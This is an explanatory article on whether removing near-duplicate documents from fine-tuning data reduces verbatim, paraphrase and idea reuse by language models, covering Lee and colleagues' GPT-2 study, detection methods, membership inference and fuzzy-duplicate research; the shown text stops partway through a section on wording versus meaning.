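# Removing similar examples from fine-tuning data to reduce how often language models reuse text

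## Fine-tuning, text reuse and the idea of removing similar examples

Language models sometimes reproduce text they learned from, whether by copying a passage word for word, rewording it, or giving its content at a different length, usually without mentioning the source. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a general model further on a specialised collection such as patents or medical papers, adds a particular difficulty because the documents in such a collection often overlap heavily. One proposed remedy is to delete documents that closely resemble each other, or that resemble what the model has already learned, and fine-tune on the rest. Lee, Le and colleagues proposed this in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2023, first circulated in 2022) after studying GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

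### Training a language model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while the German word *Trägheit* is split into three tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's toy example, which has a vocabulary of four words, the probabilities after "so long and thanks for" are 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

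Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next word is *all*, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is *that*, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. GPT-2 was pretrained on about 8 million web documents, and its four versions have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

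A model that predicted every word of its training documents with certainty would have a loss of zero, so nothing in this objective discourages copying. Dongwon Lee, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, made a similar point in *Beyond memorization*, Penn State's account of the work, saying that researchers taught models to mimic human writing "without teaching them how not to plagiarize properly".

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Makers of chatbots fine-tune on instructions paired with good responses. Other developers fine-tune on plain documents from one field so that the output takes on that field's vocabulary and form. Lee and colleagues did this to make three models from the smallest GPT-2, using 250,000 abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, 200,000 papers from a COVID-19 collection called Cord-19, and about 278,000 patent claims.

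Text repeats in collections like these for ordinary reasons. Journals attach the same legal text to every article. Part of a statement on copyright and authors' rights from BMJ, a medical publisher, appears 588 times in Cord-19. Patent claims follow templates ("The method of claim 1, further comprising"). Papers on one disease also tend to open with the same background, and Lee and colleagues trained the COVID-19 model on little else, because they kept only the first five paragraphs of each paper, starting from the introduction. The arXiv abstracts cover physics, computer science and economics, so they probably overlap less.

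### Turning probabilities into text

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding method chooses one at each step. Jurafsky and Martin describe two simple methods and their faults. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which produces generic and repetitive text. Random sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, but it picks odd words too often because there are so many unlikely tokens that their small probabilities add up. Three common methods modify random sampling.

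The model turns raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature sampling first divides the scores by a number *t*. In the toy example, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Setting *t* = 1 changes nothing, while *t* = 0.5 doubles the gaps between scores and raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and at *t* = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

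Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, these are *all* and *the*. Their probabilities add up to 0.77, and dividing each by 0.77 makes them sum to 1 again.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, *all* and *the* add up to only 0.77, so the set also includes *your*, which brings the total to 0.92. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.92 gives the new probabilities.

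| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Top-p, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| *the* | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| *your* | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| *that* | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p because no fixed *k* suits every step. A small *k* excludes good tokens when many continuations are reasonable, and a large *k* admits bad ones when only one or two are. The number of tokens top-p keeps varies with the shape of the distribution. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.8 keeps only that token, so it is certain to be chosen, while top-k with *k* = 2 still leaves the runner-up a small chance. This difference matters for copying because one would expect very confident predictions in the middle of a passage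 the model has memorized. According to Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes, top-p is by far the most popular truncation method.

In the GPT-2 study, "temperature" means plain random sampling at a temperature of exactly 1, with no truncation. It is the baseline for the top-k and top-p results.

### Three kinds of reuse

Earlier research on copying by language models was almost entirely limited to exact matches. Lee and colleagues adopted a broader classification from research on human plagiarism.

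Verbatim reuse is exact copying. For example, their COVID-19 model reproduced the BMJ notice, including the grammatical error in "I, the Submitting Author has the right to grant".

Paraphrase reuse keeps the content of a passage but changes the words or their order. For example, one training document describes natural killer cells as important in the first line of immune defence against viral infection. The model wrote that the development of these cells is important to the immune system because it provides a first line of defence against diverse pathogens.

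Idea reuse keeps the core content of a text but shortens or lengthens it. In one example, two training sentences list the usual symptoms of COVID-19 and the conditions that often accompany it. The matching output covers the same material in a longer passage, with mild symptoms first, then severe ones, then hypertension, obesity and diabetes.

Lee and colleagues call all of this plagiarism. The word is a poor fit for the licence notice and a doubtful one for the other two examples, since the role of natural killer cells is textbook knowledge and two people could easily write both sentences independently. Lee and colleagues don't separate harmless matches from harmful ones, and treat every match as a problem on the grounds that academic and legal writing prizes originality. The term "text reuse" covers the same matches but leaves open whether anyone has done wrong.

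### Memorisation is a different matter

A model can retain text from its training data (memorisation) without that text appearing in its output (reuse). Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorisation as a property of the trained model, which places unusually high probability on particular sequences from its training data. In their example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and greedy decoding, continues with the text of the first Harry Potter book. The model has this capacity even if nobody types the fragment.

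A model can memorise a passage that no user ever sees, either because no prompt elicits it or because a filter in the finished product blocks it. Most definitions of memorisation are based on what a suitable prompt could get the model to produce. In one definition listed in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tester supplies the beginning of a training passage and checks whether the model completes it exactly. In the GPT-2 study, the researchers instead prompted the models with only the marker that separates one document from the next, and examined the output.

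Models can also reuse text without having memorised any particular source, because stock phrases are likely to appear in some existing text. To separate the two causes, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, asked chat models to write news articles about real events from before and after the end of the models' training data. Overlap with existing web text was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation therefore accounts for a good part of the overlap, but articles about the later events still matched existing text to some degree.

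The same study measured how much text models reuse when nobody is trying to provoke it. Across ordinary requests for essays, stories, tutorials and the like, 8 to 15% of the text from 2024 chat models lay inside strings of at least 50 characters that also appear word for word online. People writing comparable stories and explanations overlapped far less, with a median of zero. Fifty characters is only roughly eight or nine English words, and the researchers acknowledge that many such strings are common phrases. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, though in the worst cases nearly the whole response already existed online.

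### Why reuse matters

Copyright is the most visible concern. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most are about the use of protected works in training, but a growing number are about outputs that resemble a protected work. Infringement does not require an exact copy, so a close paraphrase may be enough. Reusing ideas is usually safer legally because copyright protects expression, not ideas. The objection to reusing ideas comes from academic norms.

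Courts also disagree about whether the model itself is a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Munich court has since ruled the same way on the music generator Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model only where the work is easy to extract. If they are right, making training text harder to extract would reduce a developer's legal risk from the model as well as from its output.

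Text reuse also raises privacy concerns, which rewording does not remove, because a paraphrase can still contain a name or telephone number. Lee and colleagues collected 1,193 distinct reused sequences from GPT-2 before any fine-tuning, and nearly 28% of them contained location information and a person's full name. They found no credit card or social security numbers. All of the material was already public, but this only partly eases the concern, because someone may have posted stolen information, and scrapers collect text regardless of how it got there.

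Aerni and colleagues point out that a user who assumes the output is new writing can unknowingly republish someone else's sentences without attribution.

### The proposal and its two versions

Researchers already knew that deleting duplicates from pretraining data reduces memorisation, a finding that Xiong and colleagues trace in their survey. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning, removing documents that were very similar even if not identical, and examined paraphrase and idea reuse as well as exact copying. They suspected that similarity within and between the datasets explained why their three fine-tuned models had behaved differently despite similar training, and they removed similar documents to test this. They suggested removal as a simple solution only afterwards. The test has two versions, which differ in what the developer compares and in which kind of reuse should fall.

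One version compares the fine-tuning documents with each other. Lee and colleagues represented each document by its word counts, giving less weight to words that are common throughout the collection, and scored pairs of documents by how similar their weighted counts were. They removed highly similar documents, using a threshold of 0.8, and trained on the rest. This is meant to reduce reuse of the fine-tuning data itself. If a hundred papers contain the same paragraph, the model should be trained on that paragraph fewer times.

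The other version compares the fine-tuning documents with the pretraining data, to reduce reuse of the *pretraining* data. This is less intuitive, since the deleted documents are not the ones the model would copy. The reasoning is that fine-tuning on familiar material exposes the model again to content from pretraining, and so strengthens its memorization of that content. Comparing every fine-tuning document with 8 million web pages would have taken too much computing time, so Lee and colleagues instead measured each document's perplexity under the original GPT-2, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well, and they removed the 30% of documents with the lowest values. This shortcut is rough, since a patent claim can have low perplexity because it closely follows something in the pretraining data, or just because patent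 claims are formulaic.

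## How text reuse is detected and counted

Researchers have to count text reuse to find out whether removing similar documents reduces it. Exact copies are easy to find with a string search. Reworded or condensed passages are harder to find because the source could be any of several hundred thousand documents and may share few phrases with the output. Lee and colleagues built a detector for exact, reworded and condensed reuse, and later studies of fine-tuned models have adopted it. The detector makes many errors, which affect some conclusions more than others.

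### The detector used on GPT-2

The detector first narrows the search to ten training documents for each generated document. Lee and colleagues loaded the training documents into Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, and used each generated document as a query. Elasticsearch ranks documents with a formula called BM25, which scores each one by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, repeats of the same word add less and less, and long documents get no advantage. The ten highest-ranked documents go on to the next stage. Lee and colleagues also tried other cutoffs on output from the largest GPT-2, and measured a reuse rate of 1.46% with 5 documents and 1.54% with 30. A longer list therefore finds little more reuse, although a paraphrase that shares almost no words with its source could rank far below thirtieth place.

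The next stage looks for matching passages within each pair of documents, using an improved version of the program that won the 2014 contest at PAN, a series of plagiarism detection competitions. The program lowercases the text and cuts words to their stems, so that "infected" matches "infecting". It turns each sentence into a vector of weighted word counts. It then scores pairs of sentences across the two documents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two sentences. High-scoring pairs become seeds. The program joins seeds that lie close together into longer passages, then discards passages that overlap or are too short. It tries two groups of settings, one for summaries and one for copying and rewording. Because the scores depend on shared words, a paraphrase with mostly new vocabulary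 may never produce a seed.

Lee and colleagues checked 200 of the program's results by hand, 50 each for no reuse and the three kinds of reuse. Only 51% of the results labeled as paraphrases were correct. Some of the errors were copies with one character changed, which should have counted as verbatim. In others, the two passages differed in a detail such as a number or a date.

Candidate paraphrases go through two additional checks. The first uses a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text rather than writing it, to estimate the probability that two sentences are paraphrases. This probability must be between 0.5 and 0.99, and the upper limit excludes near-copies. The second check requires the sentences to contain exactly the same named entities, such as people, places and dates. The whole passage counts if at least one sentence pair passes both checks. Precision for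 paraphrases rose to 0.88. Idea reuse goes through neither check, and its precision in the hand inspection was 0.62.

A verbatim match needs a shared string of at least 256 characters, and both passages in any match must be at least 150 characters long, about one long sentence. Lee and colleagues call these limits much stricter than the 50-token minimum common in earlier work, which they equate with 127 characters on average. Aerni and colleagues put 50 tokens at 150 to 200 characters. By that estimate, only the 256-character limit is clearly stricter. The reuse rate is the percentage of generated documents with at least one match, regardless of how much of the document it covers.

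### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Lee and colleagues measured both on two sets of document pairs with known answers. One set comes from PAN's 2013 competition. Its organisers made paraphrases by swapping in synonyms or translating text into another language and back, and they made cases of reused ideas with summarisation programs. Lee and colleagues built the other set from a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. They cut out 500-character strings for verbatim copies, translated sentences into German and back for paraphrases, and passed documents through two summarisation models in turn for reused ideas.

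| Kind of reuse | Precision, PAN set | Recall, PAN set | Precision, GPT-2 set | Recall, GPT-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 0.785 |
| Idea | 1.00 | 0.412 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The precision figures make the detector look too reliable. Every pair in the GPT-2 set contains reuse, so precision there only measures how often the detector confuses one kind of reuse with another. The PAN set has 1,001 pairs without reuse, but a real run compares 10,000 outputs with ten candidates each, or 100,000 pairs. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand could easily go unnoticed in the PAN set but would produce about 100 false matches in a real run.

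For idea reuse, the 0.62 from the hand inspection is probably the better guide because it comes from actual GPT-2 output. It is still rough. If it is based on about 50 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. In one published example, the patent model wrote a claim about testing electrical connections, and the detector matched it to a sentence about current passing through the earth between two ground connections, though it is hard to see what idea the two share.

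The recall figures have different weaknesses. The idea cases in both sets are machine-made summaries, and nobody knows whether passages that GPT-2 itself condenses or expands are easier or harder to find than these summaries. The tests also start from ready-made pairs, so they provide little information about sources that BM25 fails to retrieve.

### What the errors do to a measured rate

Suppose the detector flags idea reuse in 100 of 10,000 documents. If every flag is correct, a recall of 0.412 implies about 243 real cases, and a recall of 0.30 implies 333. If only 62 of the flags are correct, the totals are 150 and 207. The general formula is

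true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall.

Lee and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is true under this formula as long as precision is higher than recall. Precision exceeds recall by a wide margin for idea reuse and by less for paraphrases, where precision is 0.88 and recall is 0.72 or 0.79.

Low recall does less damage to a before-and-after comparison, provided it is the same in both conditions. These invented cases assume no false alarms:

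| Case | True rate | Recall | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recall | 5% → 3% | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.5% → 0.9% |
| Recall falls | 5% → 5% | 0.412 → 0.30 | 2.1% → 1.5% |
| Recall rises | 5% → 3.6% | 0.30 → 0.412 | 1.5% → 1.5% |

If recall is the same in both measurements, the measured rate falls by 40%, as the true rate does. But the measured fall is 0.6 percentage points instead of 2, and there are fewer detected cases to count, so chance affects the result more. If recall drops from 0.412 to 0.30, reuse appears to fall by 27% even if the true rate hasn't changed. A rise in recall of the same size would hide a real improvement.

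Recall could plausibly differ between models trained with and without near-identical documents. A model trained without them might reword its sources more freely, and the detector is worst at finding loose rewording. Lee and colleagues report recall for each kind of reuse and each test set, but not for each trained model, so their figures don't show whether it differs.

False alarms, by contrast, make the reduction in reuse look smaller than it is. Of the 100 flagged documents in the earlier example, 62 contain real reuse and 38 are false alarms. If removing similar examples cuts real reuse in half, to 31 documents, and the false alarms stay, the detector flags 69 documents. The measured reduction is then 31%, although real reuse fell by 50%.

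### Matching strings

Memorisation researchers usually test whether a model can complete a training passage exactly when given its beginning. Most use 50 tokens for the prompt and 50 for the continuation, according to Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. The tester already has the original continuation, so there is no need to search the training data for a match. But the test counts text that the right prompt can elicit, and it misses reworded text altogether.

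It also usually relies on greedy decoding, so it misses any passage in which even one token is not the model's first choice. If a model has a 1% chance of writing such a passage on each attempt, 100 random samples have a 63% chance of containing it at least once. Xiong and colleagues describe a newer definition that accounts for repeated sampling.

A correct continuation doesn't show that the model learned the passage from a particular document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. Every one of these that the researchers looked up had near-duplicates in the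 data. When they deleted every window of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the original sequences, the models still completed about 1%, and these were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Runs of consecutive tokens are called n-grams, where *n* is the length of the run. A tester can count how much of a model's ordinary output lies in n-grams that also occur in the training data, without prompting the model with training text. The result depends largely on *n*, because short n-grams pick up stock phrases and long ones miss a copied paragraph if the model has changed a word here and there. Allowing approximate matches helps. Satvaty and colleagues cite a study that accepted continuations scoring above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared n-grams, and found about twice as much memorisation as with exact matching. Compared with human judgement,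 the looser rule still produced both false positives and false negatives.

### Comparing meaning

Embeddings are meant to detect reuse even when the wording has changed. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A tester computes the cosine similarity between the output's embedding and that of every training example, and keeps the highest value. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) count a highest value above 0.8 as close alignment with a training example, and they also report results from the GPT-2 detector.

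Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison with string matching in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. For each output, they looked for the closest of 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Their main string measure was a similarity score based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. To calculate the score, they divided this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1.

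In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question and solution but different wrong options. The string score was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding score was 0.986. String matching detected almost no reproduction. Barbero and colleagues estimate that it undercounts by a factor of at least ten, partly because longer outputs consistently get lower string scores.

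That factor depends on a threshold of 0.95, which they chose by hand after reading examples, and embedding scores have a high baseline. When Barbero and colleagues prompted the same model with only the marker that separates documents, the average highest score was 0.857, compared with 0.892 for the chat prompt. Both averages are above Wang and Li's threshold of 0.8, but that threshold means little here because the two studies used different embedding models. Embeddings can also miss important details. A score of 0.986 for two texts with different numbers is reasonable for judging whether a maths problem came from the training data, but much less so if the number is a telephone number.

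The highest of 939,000 scores tends to be fairly high whatever the model writes. Removing examples from the comparison set can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. A test of removal therefore has to compare both models' output with the same set, or part of the apparent improvement will come from having fewer documents to match.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the model's loss on that text. Models tend to predict their training texts better than other texts. Stronger tests also use the loss of a reference model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

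Researchers usually summarise the results as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random training sample scores higher than a random sample from outside the training data (*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For example, three samples of each kind make nine pairs, and if the training sample scores higher in seven of them, the AUC is 0.78. A high AUC can be misleading if the two groups differ in some other way. On one speech dataset in that study, acoustic features gave an AUC of 0.998 without any access to the model.

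On pretrained models, these tests perform poorly once researchers control for such differences. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no attack with an AUC significantly above 0.5 on the openly documented Pythia models, at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models are more exposed because their datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.839 across eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method, but with a 1% false alarm rate, the new method identified only 14.6% of the training texts.

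Even a perfect AUC for membership inference would not show how often a model reuses text, because a model can memorise text without outputting it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 and found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extracting the text (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

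### Agreement by chance

Medical texts on COVID-19 list much the same symptoms, so a list like the COVID-19 model's would probably match some paper even if the model had not been trained on the collection. Working out how much of a measured rate is due to that training requires the rate for similar text from a model not trained on the collection or a writer who has not read it.

The GPT-2 study has no such figure for the fine-tuning data. Its results table gives the original GPT-2's rates against the pretraining data, but has "N/A" for the three fine-tuning collections.

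The original GPT-2 would have been a poor baseline for COVID-19 papers. Its training data predates the pandemic, and without a prompt it generates general web text, so its output would have matched few of those papers. The fine-tuned model was trained on 200,000 of the 500,000 papers in the Cord-19 collection, so Lee and colleagues could have made a better baseline by comparing its output with 200,000 of the remaining papers. The difference between the match rates for the two groups would be a fair estimate of the reuse due to training on the first group. The estimate would be somewhat too low, because text like the BMJ licence notice probably appears in both groups and would count as a chance match even where the model had copied it.

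*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured a baseline using nearly the same detector. The researchers gave models the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 training inputs and compared the output with the rest of each input, before and after fine-tuning. The models were Google's T5-base and a small version of GPT-Neo, an open model of the same general type as GPT-2.

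| Model and fine-tuning task | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, news summaries | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| T5-base, medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| GPT-Neo, news summaries | 25.2% | 44.3% |
| GPT-Neo, medical dialogue | 2.5% | 7.8% |

For T5-base, the rate before fine-tuning was 63% of the rate after fine-tuning on news but only 19% on medical dialogue, so a correction from one collection cannot be applied to another. The absolute rates are not comparable with those for GPT-2, because Zeng and colleagues accepted matches of 50 characters, kept paraphrases classified with low confidence, and prompted the models with real training text. Their baseline also can't be treated as pure chance, because the base models may have seen some of the news articles in pretraining.

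The baseline also needs to match the type of writing. Aerni and colleagues found at least three times as much overlap with web text in chat models' explanatory writing as in their creative writing. Human baselines can also contain copied text. Some reviewers in their sample of film reviews had plagiarised, so the average overlap for human authors was over 7%, although the median was zero.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a model's loss. After they fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts, its average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source. About 84% of the improvement therefore came from learning the field rather than the particular texts.

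The strictest baseline is a second model trained on everything except the text in question. Xiong and colleagues describe this approach, called counterfactual memorisation. Training a new model for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers leave out groups of documents at a time.

A missing baseline matters less for a before-and-after comparison than for a single rate. If both models write about the same subjects, chance matches should be about equally common in each, so they are unlikely to cause a large fall in measured reuse on their own. Like other false alarms, they make removal look less effective than it is, and deleting more documents will not get rid of them.

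## Why similar training examples lead to reuse

Removing similar documents can reduce reuse only if the similarity helps cause it. The evidence that it does is strong for documents that share wording. For documents that share meaning but few words, two studies from 2026 seem to disagree, partly because they measured different things.

### How copies add up

Each training step on a passage changes the model's parameters to make that passage more probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, *that* was the least likely word after "so long and thanks for", with a probability of 0.08. Suppose the training data contains "so long and thanks for that". A training step raises the correct word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. If the step size is 0.5 (a large value, chosen for illustration), one copy raises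 the probability of *that* from 0.08 to 0.14. The next four copies raise it to 0.23, 0.34, 0.44 and 0.54. From the third copy on, *that* is the most likely word, so greedy decoding would choose it.

A real model computes its scores from parameters that all of its training text shares, rather than storing separate scores for every context. At each step, the training software calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Two copies of a passage have nearly the same gradient, so their effects add up. A copy with a few words changed still contains mostly the same contexts followed by the same words, so its gradient should be similar too. Training on unrelated text moves the parameters in other directions and can undo part of the effect.

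Small increases in the probability of each token make a whole passage much more likely, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, plain random sampling has about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60%.

### Exact copies

The main early evidence on repetition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted the GPT-Neo models with passages from The Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training set, and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages that occur between 2 and 900 times, each doubling of the number of copies raised the share completed by roughly the same number of percentage points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the test passages. A GPT-2 model of similar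 size, trained on different data, completed about 6%, so most of GPT-Neo's successes were not just easy guesses. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the test sample, so the 40% doesn't apply to The Pile as a whole.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel studied the same relationship that year in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Carlini and colleagues agreed that deduplication helps, but warned that it would not prevent all leakage, because their models also completed some passages that had only a few copies in the training data.

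Passages that occur often on the web differ from other passages in more than their frequency. A licence notice, for example, is both common and formulaic. To separate the effect of repetition from such differences, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, assigned the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into web text up to 256 times each, then pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, a loss-based membership inference test on passages from little-known books had an AUC of 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64.

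The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of text than in 100 billion. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout training.

Fine-tuning makes reuse more likely because the dataset is small and the model sees it last. The timing result also fits the idea that fine-tuning on familiar material refreshes what a model learned in pretraining, but the timing experiments covered only pretraining, so they don't test this directly.

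### Fuzzy duplicates

A fuzzy duplicate is a copy of a sequence with some tokens replaced, inserted or reordered. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, searched a version of The Pile for fuzzy duplicates of 100-token sequences that occur in it at least 32 times. Almost 30% of these sequences had at least one variant with four or fewer tokens changed, and 10% had more such variants than exact copies. Studies of this dataset that count only exact copies may therefore attribute to them some of the effect of fuzzy duplicates.

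Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of fuzzy duplicates directly by fine-tuning CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They wanted to help publishers hide "copyright traps" in their texts, which are unusual sequences that a publisher could later test for in a model. Deduplication would remove these traps if they were identical. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and made nine variants of every sequence. They inserted each original and its variants at random places in one of 100 public-domain books, trained the model on the books once, and ran a membership inference test on the originals.

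With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each variant lowered it to 0.87, replacing 16 lowered it to 0.78, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy without variants gave 0.59, so even variants with a third of their tokens changed increased the model's memorization of the original.

These figures make fuzzy duplicates look more like exact copies than they are, because each additional copy raises the AUC by less as the AUC approaches its maximum of 1, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 could represent several copies.

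Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, solved this problem by converting the AUC into a number of exact copies. They used nearly the same design, mostly with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and trained additional models on one exact copy of each sequence, two copies, and so on up to ten. They could then look up how many exact copies gave the same AUC as an original with nine variants. Their measure, the exact duplicate equivalent, is

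(equivalent number of exact copies − 1) ÷ (number of sequences inserted − 1).

Subtracting 1 excludes the original, so the result is one variant's effect as a fraction of an exact copy's. In one run with ten tokens replaced per variant, the original and its nine variants had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each variant therefore had 5.36 ÷ 9, or about 0.60, of the effect of an exact copy. The average over five runs was 0.65.

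| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | Exact duplicate equivalent | Original plus nine variants, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing ten tokens lowers the AUC by only 0.04, but removing about three of the ten copies would have the same effect. The results were similar for Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Across the four models, a variant with ten tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was worth 0.13 to 0.19.

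Inserted tokens did less damage. Shilov and colleagues split each sequence into runs of 20 tokens and put random tokens between the runs. A variant was worth 0.83 of an exact copy with one random token in each gap, and 0.70 with ten. When they scattered the runs across the whole dataset to measure what the runs contribute on their own, the value was 0.48. The model had therefore learned something about how the runs fit together despite the insertions. They suggest, but haven't tested, that attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model predicts the next one, learns to give random insertions little weight. Across both replacements and insertions, variants with about 10% of their tokens edited were worth between 0.6 and 0.8 of an exact copy.

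Token order mattered more. When the researchers shuffled runs of tokens so that 10% of all token pairs were in reverse order, a variant's value fell to about 0.53. Further shuffling lowered the value less. When they shuffled runs of ten tokens so that half of all pairs were reversed, the value was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same runs were scattered through the dataset.

To measure output as well as retention, Shilov and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each sequence and scored the continuation with BLEU. For the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the average score was 0.062 with one copy, 0.175 with ten exact copies, and 0.108 when nine of the ten had ten tokens replaced. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.059, 0.308 and 0.170. In both models, the fuzzy duplicates raised the score less than half as much as exact copies did. This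 may be because extraction increases faster with the later copies, which would be consistent with a value of 0.65 per variant. Still, it suggests that fuzzy duplicates matter less for output than the membership results imply. Scores also varied widely between sequences, and even with ten exact copies the smaller model completed only 4 of the 100 perfectly.

Fuzzy duplicates are common in real data. SlimPajama, a pretraining collection of 627 billion tokens, still contains many of them even though its makers removed near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in the collection and estimated that each also has 4,000 variants within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These counts are not typical of the collection, because the researchers chose heavily repeated sequences, but more than 700,000 sequences occur at least 1,000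 times. Some of the variants come from Wikipedia articles on French communes. Like patent claims, these articles follow a template, and only the name and a few details change. When the researchers repeated the training experiment with real variants from SlimPajama, a variant with up to ten edits was worth 0.71 of an exact copy, and one with 41 to 50 edits was worth 0.32.

### Shared wording or shared meaning

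A fuzzy duplicate usually keeps much of the original's wording and meaning, so either could cause its effect. Shilov and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of wording from that of meaning.

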